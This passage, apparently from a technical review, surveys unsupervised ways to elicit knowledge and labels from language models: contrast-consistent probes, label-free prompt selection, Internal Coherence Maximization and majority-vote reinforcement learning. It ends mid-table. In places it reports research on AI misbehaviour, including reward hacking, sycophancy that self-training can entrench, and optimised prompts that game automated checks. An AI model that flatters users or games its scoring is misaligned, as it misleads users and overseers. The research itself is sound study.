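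At first sight this shouldn't be possible. Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same score and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can happen. A model may represent a combination of two features along a direction of its own. Suppose one direction has these values:

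| Extra word | Text says "positive" | Text says "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The average of each column of texts is 0, so normalisation changes nothing. A probe on this direction gives the two texts in every pair opposite, confident scores. It therefore has a low loss, yet it labels every Banana prompt "positive" and every Shed prompt "negative", regardless of the review.

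Real datasets rarely contain anything this artificial, so the researchers also tried a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. Label-free probes on Chinchilla mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned T5 model, where it became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

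Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, and it fits the results equally well.

A third experiment had more mixed results. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The prompt didn't state her answer to the final question, which rules out simple word matching. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. Other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate, and so did CCS on the instruction-tuned model.

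Laurito and colleagues repeated several of these tests on newer models and found weaker effects. With random words, CCS on Mistral-7B got 53% of the reviews right, close to guessing. With Alice's opinion it got 56%, but few of the probes had switched to predicting what Alice thought. They also couldn't reproduce one of the results on topic labels, where ordinary CCS was already accurate on all three models they tried. The experiments show that a label-free probe can track a prominent distraction instead of the right answer, but stress tests on more realistic data are a better guide to how often that would happen on ordinary data.

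### Does the special loss matter?

Principal component analysis, a much simpler method, does almost as well as CCS. It finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair, then split the pairs at zero along that direction. This averaged 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. They took this as evidence that the consistency condition contributes little.

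That conclusion needs some qualification, because principal component analysis rewards consistency too. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes the average of each equal to zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*],

where E means the average over all pairs. As Laurito and colleagues note, the first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two texts lie on opposite sides, which resembles consistency. So the similar results don't show that consistency is irrelevant. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from building contrast pairs and looking for a prominent difference between them, and that the special loss adds little.

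Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but an untrained probe can do better. Fabien Roger tested probes with random weights and found that they averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Part of the reason is that the scoring rule reverses the answers of any probe that scores below 50%. The rest of the gain suggests that the difference between true and false answers in these datasets affects many directions. Trained CCS probes still did better than random ones, but a score of 75% on an easy task, reported without a random baseline, is little evidence that training helped. Farquhar and colleagues used Roger's random probe as the lower baseline in their experiments.

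### Is truth one of only a few candidates?

In 2022, a year before Farquhar and colleagues published their theorems, Burns suggested why rival features might be manageable. A model may have only a few features that behave like truth, such as one for what the model takes to be true and one for what most people believe. CCS would then only need to produce a short list that includes the model's knowledge, and researchers could use a further test to pick out the right feature.

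Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these belief systems is roughly consistent, so each could achieve a low loss. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't exclude them, because a well-informed person's beliefs mostly follow those rules too.

Roger's experiments suggest there are many candidates, though they don't settle the question. He ran CCS repeatedly, each time preventing it from using the directions it had already found. Even the twentieth probe was nearly as accurate as the first. This would be harmless if all twenty sorted new questions the same way, but a serious problem if they agreed only on questions with known answers. High accuracy on those questions can't rule out the second possibility.

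The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a related objection. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the two found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. For example, a probe that tracked popular belief would pass the consistency check, because if most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation. That probe would be wrong wherever popular belief is wrong, and label-free methods are supposed to avoid those misconceptions.

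CCS can still work despite this objection. The original results show that, on many ordinary datasets, the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair corresponds to which one is true. But consistency doesn't guarantee this for other models or datasets.

### Attempted repairs

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation to remove distractions before training. The method averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel the difference between true and false but preserve anything the texts share, such as the word "Banana". An algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the researcher normalises each group separately. In the example above, the average for "positive" texts within the Banana group is +1. Subtracting it leaves 0, and the same happens in the other three cells, so the distraction disappears.

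On Mistral-7B, the results were:

| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

This is a large improvement in three of the four cases, but the method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about truth. It also works best when the distraction splits the data into clear groups, as two random words do. A group in which nearly every answer is yes could lose much of its truth signal, for the same reason that unbalanced datasets cause trouble. And the method doesn't help distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a simulated character as believing.

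Other repairs change the loss. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues tried a loss called Midpoint-Displacement. One setting produced a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS, and a better setting produced one that seemed slightly more accurate than CCS. Their probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which suggests that a probe can sort statements well even if its outputs make little sense as probabilities.

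CCS training also doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset, according to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025). Burns and colleagues dealt with this by training each probe ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss, while Farquhar and colleagues reported every run. Keeping the lowest-loss run can discard runs that failed to optimise, but it won't reliably discard a probe that distinguishes Banana from Shed, because that probe's loss may be just as low as that of a probe that tracks truth.

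### How the prompt changes the direction

Small changes in a prompt's wording shouldn't much affect a probe that has found a model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with questions designed to expose common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, and a prompt that attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did better with either of the last two prompts than with the plain one.

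Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B that helps explain why. The accuracy of CCS rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor. The accuracy of the principal component rose from 66% to 79% with either of the other prompts. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with all three. The wording therefore changed how prominent the information about the right answers was, which matters for label-free methods, but not how much of it a linear probe could find. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference, since there was no separate distraction to remove. Someone without an answer key would have no obvious way to tell which prompt had worked best.

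More recent work suggests that there may be no single truth direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that these directions vary greatly between a model's layers. They appear in earlier layers for factual questions and later ones for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions and how well probes carried over to other settings. A probe that works on simple facts may therefore be reading the wrong layer for a question that takes several reasoning steps.

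Adding background text to a prompt has a similar effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how far truth directions rotate when a statement comes with context. The directions still seem to affect the models' behaviour. Pushing activations along them flipped nearly all the models' true-or-false judgements, except in a Qwen model, where the effect was less consistent. This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it shows that the models' judgements depend on the directions. However, the directions may represent something other than truth, such as what the model is about to answer.

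The most precise measurements of prompt dependence come from work on a different concept, whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to detect this by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use from its average activations on prompts that announce a test. He compared them using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions built from the same wording but different questions had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be far less similar, so the directions built from different wordings did have something in common.

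Noël didn't test CCS or truth probes, and his ten main models were small (at most 7 billion parameters). But his results show why a probe can look stable when it isn't. Adding more questions in the same wording would have made the direction look almost perfectly reproducible. He recommends using many wordings and reporting the result for each. Combining several wordings in one training set may not be enough for CCS, because Farquhar and colleagues tried this and saw no major effect on accuracy.

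## Can prompts and training labels be chosen without an answer key?

The wording of a prompt affects both a model's answers and the probes that read its activations. A developer who has an answer key can try several prompts and keep the one that gives the most accurate answers. Keeping the prompt that makes the model most confident doesn't require a key, but some prompts make a model confident by pushing it towards the same answer every time.

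### Answers that depend on the question

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, tackled this problem with mutual information, which measures how much a model's answer depends on the question. With *X* for the question and *Y* for the model's answer, the formula is

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*).

We estimate H(*Y*) by averaging the model's answer probabilities over all the questions and taking the entropy of that average. This estimate is high if the model uses all the possible answers about equally often. We estimate H(*Y*|*X*) by taking the entropy of the model's answer probabilities for each question and averaging those entropies. This estimate is low if the model is confident on each question. A prompt therefore scores well if it leads to confident answers that vary from question to question.

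Suppose a developer has a set of film reviews, half of them positive, and wants the model to say whether each one is positive. Four prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Chance of "yes" for positive reviews | Chance of "yes" for negative reviews | H(*Y*) | Average entropy of each answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 bits |
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits |
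| C | 20% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| D | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

Prompt A makes the model the most confident, but its answers contain no information about the reviews, so A scores zero. Prompt B leaves the model less sure and scores higher. But prompt C, which gets most of the reviews wrong, scores the same as B. A prompt that led the model to sort reviews by length could also match B's score.

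Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of eight datasets and ranked them using 500 questions per dataset. With GPT-3, the largest of their eight models, the top-ranked prompt was better than the average prompt on every dataset and the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. Two unlabelled questions were enough to choose a prompt much better than average, but with enough labelled questions, choosing by accuracy often worked better.

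The method was less reliable on two of the datasets, particularly with smaller models. One task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the best prompt got only 54% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Mutual information can only rank the available prompts, so the highest-ranked one may still be useless. The researchers warn that users need some idea of how high mutual information must be on a given task before they can rely on it, which in practice means having some correct answers.

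Mutual information also favours an even spread of answers, which is a mistake if the true answers are uneven. If 90% of the reviews are positive, a prompt that gets every review right with full confidence scores only 0.47 bits. A prompt that confidently calls half of the reviews negative scores 1 bit, although it is at most 60% accurate.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared mutual information with other label-free methods in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, using 13 datasets with 100 prompts for each. They found that most of the other methods roughly correspond to one part of the mutual information formula. One measures only how evenly the final answers are spread, and it did well on balanced datasets but poorly on unbalanced ones. Another picks whichever prompt makes the model most confident on each question. It also did well on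 balanced datasets, but the researchers expect it to fail when a model collapses to one overconfident answer, as with prompt A.

No method was best in every case. The best existing one reached 88% of the ideal prompt's score, and a new combination reached 95%. The combination was developed on the same 13 datasets, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. The study also left out highly unbalanced datasets, and no answer made up more than 60% of any dataset it kept. This may be why mutual information, which favors an even spread of answers, still did best of the existing methods on the unbalanced datasets that remained.

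Another option is to choose the prompt whose answers most often match the majority answer across all prompts. This method comes from Liao and colleagues (2022), and Yang and colleagues included it in their comparison. It could fail if most of the prompts are bad. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses a similar majority vote to train the model itself. If more than half of the wordings lead to the same answer, that answer becomes a pseudo-label, and training makes it more likely under every wording. Both methods can reduce errors that depend on wording. But a misconception that shows up under most wordings will still be the majority answer, and training will then make it more likely under the other wordings too.

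### Letting a model judge the prompts

Newer methods write new prompts as well as choosing between existing ones. Most use a language model as a judge to compare the answers from two prompts and pick the better set. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has one model propose a new prompt and another answer three sample questions with it. If the judge picks the new answers, the new prompt replaces the old one. Ten rounds of this process cost about $0.15.

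Across five benchmarks, the resulting prompts averaged 66.9, compared with 66.6 for the best of five methods that used correct answers and 65.0 for the best standard prompt. These small differences suggest that correct answers added little here. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers. Xiang and colleagues say that their method steers prompts towards the model's own understanding of the task. The method cannot correct that understanding if it is wrong.

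*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which prompts compete in pairs, a Llama model judges them, and the winners are used to create new prompts. This was the most accurate label-free method on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, but it depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. When two prompts led to different answers, the judge picked the right one 89% of the time on a task about tracking objects but only 59% of the time on one about geometric shapes, where guessing would get 50%.

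The tournament was then run on a fixed set of 20 prompts for each task. With a perfect judge, it found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the Llama judge, its leading prompt on the shapes task stayed around sixth to eighth best. Replacing Llama with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the judge's accuracy on that task from 59% to 87%, and the tournament then found better prompts. But this only works if developers have a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and they may lack one on the hardest questions.

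Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimises for the judge's standard of quality and may favour a style that the judge scores highly. When two prompts on these tasks lead to the same answer, the judge compares the quality of the reasoning, so a prompt can win without making the model more accurate. On a separate set of open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues had models from other companies score the answers against reference answers. All of these models gave higher scores to the new method's prompts than to those from the method of Xiang and colleagues, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, so the gain on those questions wasn't due only to the original judge's bias.

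Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, ran their prompt optimiser with and without correct answers attached to the training questions. The results were similar on six of nine tasks, but on the other three the version without answers did much worse:

| Task | With correct answers | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.8% | 67.7% |
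| Naming geometric shapes | 91.5% | 80.7% |

On the pronoun task, adding more unlabelled questions didn't help, probably because the judge couldn't reliably identify the better answers. The comparison may also overstate how well the label-free version performs. The method picks its final prompt by accuracy on a separate set of questions when one is available, so these runs may still have used some correct answers.

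They also describe "prompt hacking", in which an optimised prompt meets the criteria in a way nobody wanted. One of their tests used 148 writing instructions that a program could check. An instruction to write at least 50 sentences might become an instruction to write exactly 65, which makes the check easier to pass but restricts the answer needlessly. A model acting as judge flagged 37% of their prompts for prompt hacking, compared with 86% for TextGrad, an earlier optimiser. It also flagged 13% of the original instructions, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates. The two methods passed the checks about equally often (82.4% and 84.5%), so the pass rates barely reflected the difference in prompt hacking.

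More detailed ratings from the judge don't remove this problem. *UPA* (2026) has its judge rate one answer as slightly or significantly better than the other. This gives the search more information about the judge's preferences, but the judge can be wrong about large differences as well as small ones.

### Labels that predict one another

Training a model requires labels as well as prompts. Wen and colleagues call their method for producing them Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It turns a task into a list of claims that a pretrained model can label true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

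U = α*P* − *C*.

*P* is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds the results. *P* is highest when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognise. *C* counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between *P* and *C* and usually starts at 50.

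Identical labels get a high *P*, because a model that has just read a hundred claims all labelled "true" will expect the next label to be "true" as well, whatever the claim says. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

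The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the score works:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | *P* | *C* | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −10.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |

*C* is 4 in the middle row because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs in both orders. The sensible labels score higher than the reversed ones because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means. This is an advantage over CCS, whose loss is the same when every answer is reversed. But with these numbers, giving every claim the same label still scores highest, even after the penalty for contradictions.

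Wen and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. When two labels contradict each other, ICM tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, this rules out the middle row and leaves the sensible labels with the highest score.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, since 1,000 claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on so that it doesn't get stuck. It starts with about eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

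1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the current labels.
3. Repair any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it changes U by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(Δ/*T*).

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. At the first step, the search has about a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5. By the thousandth step, *T* is about 1.3, and that chance has fallen to 2%. The search can correct early mistakes because it can return to claims it has already labelled. Accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers deliberately made all the starting labels wrong.

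### The original results

ICM came close to training on correct labels wherever Wen and colleagues could make that comparison. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others:

| Task | ICM labels | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
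| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

On Alpaca, ICM is compared with human opinions. Each training example had a label from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM may have done better than the human labels partly because a single person's label is noisy.

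The researchers also took the correct labels and changed some at random until they were as accurate as the ICM labels. Prompts with the ICM labels worked better than prompts with these altered labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's errors fit the model's understanding of the task, which would make the labels easier to learn from. If so, that helps accuracy on these tests, but it also means that the errors are systematic and that training would reinforce them.

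They then tried ICM on a commercial model. A pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant through reinforcement learning. To handle long texts, they used fine-tuning instead of a long prompt. They split the data into parts, trained on all but one, and used the resulting model to relabel the remaining part.

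The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained the same way with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, so the two assistants were about equally good at getting high scores from that model, but not necessarily equally correct. The unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than the one with human labels when both used 5,000 examples.

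In an earlier version of the experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used smaller Claude models. The reward model trained without human labels was more accurate than the human-supervised one, and another model rated the resulting assistant higher. The comparison was less favourable to ICM with the stronger model. This is a little surprising, since ICM should benefit from a model's greater knowledge, but a stronger model may also learn more from good labels.

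Both assistants still depended on human input, because people had to describe what they wanted. Wen and colleagues tested ICM without such a description, using an imaginary person who prefers poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", counted that one as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. No label-free method could have succeeded, because nothing in the task revealed the preference. But the test shows that ICM can produce labels for a different question from the one the developer has in mind, and the developer couldn't tell this from a high score.

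### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its performance. They used the same four datasets and left out the search for mutually predictable labels.

Examples may mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, even if their labels are wrong. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on the maths task and 13 on the misconception task, compared with no examples. But random labels lowered accuracy on the blog task, and on the maths task accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones.

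The logical checks also helped. When a model accepted two different answers to the same maths problem, the researchers kept only the one it was more confident in. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected labels. On Alpaca and the maths task, this worked almost as well as training on correct labels.

Another method, bootstrapping, uses a model's answers as examples for its next attempt. The model first labels some claims without any examples. Those labelled claims become the examples in an eight-example prompt, which the model uses to label more claims for a longer prompt. One round was enough to do as well as correctly labelled examples on the blog task, while the maths task needed at least two. Further rounds added no more than one or two points. Using only the labels in which the model was most confident made little difference after several rounds.

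These results suggest that much of ICM's gain comes from showing the model the format of the task, removing contradictions and reusing the model's own answers. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping may increase it indirectly. Each new label is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given the previous labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with a theoretical argument. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as exact or approximate ways to maximise coherence, which it defines as the joint probability of a model's behaviour across different situations. That could explain why bootstrapping and ICM give similar results. According to one of its theorems, this kind of self-improvement works when the model's initial expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data. The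 sun poems don't meet this condition, since the model has no reason to expect a preference for the sun. It's hard to know whether the condition holds for a question that nobody can answer.

More data mostly didn't help the simple methods, and it sometimes hurt them. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets for the maths task and Alpaca, some runs collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. In those runs, the model kept producing new labels as it trained, so its errors could feed back into the next set. Fixing the labels before training prevented the collapse, but the larger training sets still didn't improve results. They didn't test ICM at this scale.

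### Problems with the ICM experiments

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping the search when accuracy peaked would have given better labels, but nobody could identify that point without an answer key.

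Shrivastava and colleagues found a more serious problem with TruthfulQA, a dataset that has several possible answers to each question, some true and some false. They report that the consistency check forced two answers to share a label if their correct labels matched, and to have different labels otherwise. Applying this rule requires information from the answer key. If the model is certain that one answer is false, the check can then reveal the correct labels of all the others.

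This weakens the 90.9% result, but the leak probably doesn't explain all of it. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical checks, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca, removing them nearly always led ICM to give every example the same label.

A smaller flaw was an extra space at the end of the prompts. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the next word, so after a stray space they tend to predict a number. Removing the extra space improved accuracy slightly for prompts with no examples and more for prompts with randomly labelled ones. The original comparisons may therefore have made simple prompting look worse than it is.

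ICM is also slow, because checking each new label requires rerunning the model on all the examples it has already labelled. Labelling *n* examples takes at least roughly *n*²/2 runs, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

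### Which account is more convincing?

Some evidence supports the original results. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of them at first, so they repeated the experiment on data files with the labels removed, and one member of the team reproduced the findings with different code and a different model. The failed reproductions involved only two of the four datasets.

A separate group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, also reported success with ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, which used it to label moral judgements with four open models. On a collection of everyday judgements, the labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time for every model. The results were weaker at choosing the more pleasant of two outcomes, where accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama model and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

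They also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for different groups of people. ICM made errors on 4.1% of the statements, compared with 9.9% for chat models and 12% for pretrained ones. This is weaker evidence, because the expected answer seems to be "true" for every statement, so an algorithm could get a perfect score by giving them all the same label.

Both sides' results support the claim that pretrained models can produce useful labels for tasks like these. The methods of Shrivastava and colleagues did nearly as well as training on correct labels, without using ICM's search. The evidence that the search itself adds much is considerably weaker, because simpler methods almost match it and other researchers have struggled to make it work. Anyone who wants to label data this way should probably start with bootstrapping and logical checks, which take much less computation.

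These tests were also fairly easy. The answers were roughly balanced, every question had an answer that the researchers treated as correct, and no other feature stood out more than the right answer. Matching correct labels under these conditions is weak evidence that a method would work on questions where a common misconception is more prominent than the truth.

### Training on a model's own labels can reinforce bad habits

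Labels that a model writes for itself can also pass on other parts of its behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) studied this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models wrote new answers to train on, and the researchers tested several ways of choosing or improving those answers, such as keeping the most confident of three or keeping only answers that stayed the same in a different format.

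The effect depended on the type of misbehaviour. Training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the two most effective methods did so in 80% of runs. But training increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, more often than it reduced it. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made the models less sycophantic. In the sycophancy tests, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7) and ask if that's right.

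Africa and Mani proved that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and that choosing from more answers makes it more common still. The flaw becomes rarer if higher-scoring answers are less likely to have it. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident, and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 20% of its hesitant answers. A random answer is then wrong 30% of the time. If a developer keeps the most confident of three answers, the error rate rises to 37.5%, because at least one of the three is confident seven times out of eight.

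This doesn't explain everything they observed. Much of the reduction in reward hacking and similar problems also appeared when the models trained on their own answers without any selection. Selecting or revising the answers mattered more for sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that training of this kind weakens behaviour that changes easily with the wording or the sample and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. A model that agrees with its users every time is consistent, so a consistency check would keep its sycophantic answers.

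## Why does rewarding a model for agreeing with itself help at first?

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model on its own answers. The model attempts each question many times, a rule scores every attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For maths problems, developers usually score attempts against an answer key. Without a key, they can score an attempt by whether it matches the model's other attempts, or by how confident the model was while writing it. Both methods have raised accuracy a lot, at least for a while, even though the scores contain no outside information about which answer is right.

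### Rewards from votes and from certainty

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions they would later be tested on, but without the answers. They called this test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each answer *y* then gets the reward

*r*(*y*) = 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

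*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward on ordinary training questions and called the method self-rewarded training. In the record-label example, the six samples that name label A would earn 1 and the other four would earn 0. Training takes a new vote each time a question comes up, so the pseudo-label can change as the model changes.

Certainty rewards don't need a vote. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Call that set of probabilities *p*ₜ for the token at position *t*, and let the answer have *n* tokens. Three common rewards are:

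| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/*n*) Σ KL(*U* ‖ *p*ₜ) | Probabilities far from *U*, an even spread over the vocabulary |
| Negative entropy | −(1/*n*) Σ H(*p*ₜ) | Little uncertainty about each next token |
| Sequence probability | *p*₁(*y*₁) × *p*₂(*y*₂) × … × *p*ₙ(*y*ₙ) | An answer that the model was likely to write |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The simplest reward is the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of its token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36.

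### Why the majority's share keeps growing

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the voting reward does to the answers to one question. They start from a standard objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for changing the model:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model).

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The new model that maximises this objective multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Majority answers have a reward of 1, so the multiplier is e^(1/β). For all other answers it is e⁰, or 1. If the majority answer had a share *p* before the update, its new share is

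*p*′ = *p* e^(1/β) / (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose β is 1 and the most common answer is wrong. It has 40% of the probability, the right answer has 35%, and various other wrong answers share the remaining 25%. The majority's 0.40 becomes 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087, and the total becomes 1.087 + 0.60 = 1.687. Dividing by this total gives the majority 64% and the right answer 21%. Repeating the calculation from each new model gives:

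| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer starts only five percentage points behind, but after three rounds the model almost never gives it. If the 40% answer had been right, the same calculation would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. Training that concentrates probability on the answers a model already favours is called sharpening. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7, much as a person might after finding new evidence for it, although the training adds no evidence and only counts the same preference again.

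The example assumes that each round measures the penalty from the latest model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the majority would stop at 64%. Real training also takes only a small step towards the optimum each round, and He and colleagues left the penalty out of their default runs. The example is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed.

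He and colleagues prove that the majority's share converges to 100% if the majority answer stays the same in every round and each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The remaining gap then shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. If every update reaches the optimum, that factor approaches e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β is 1. The model ends up giving only the original majority answer, although it may still reach it by different lines of reasoning. They checked this on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per round. The majority answers never changed, and their shares rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 rounds.

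With fewer samples, the majority answer is more likely to change by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from a model's tendency to favour a wrong answer. Taking more samples reduces the sampling error, but if the model favours a wrong answer, it also makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Wang and colleagues point out that, generally, nobody can detect a wrong majority without outside information, because it can look as decisive as a right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer keeps earning rewards and gaining votes, and proposes breaking this cycle by checking answers with outside tools.

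### How large are the early gains?

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the questions from each benchmark. These are the percentages of single answers that were right before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
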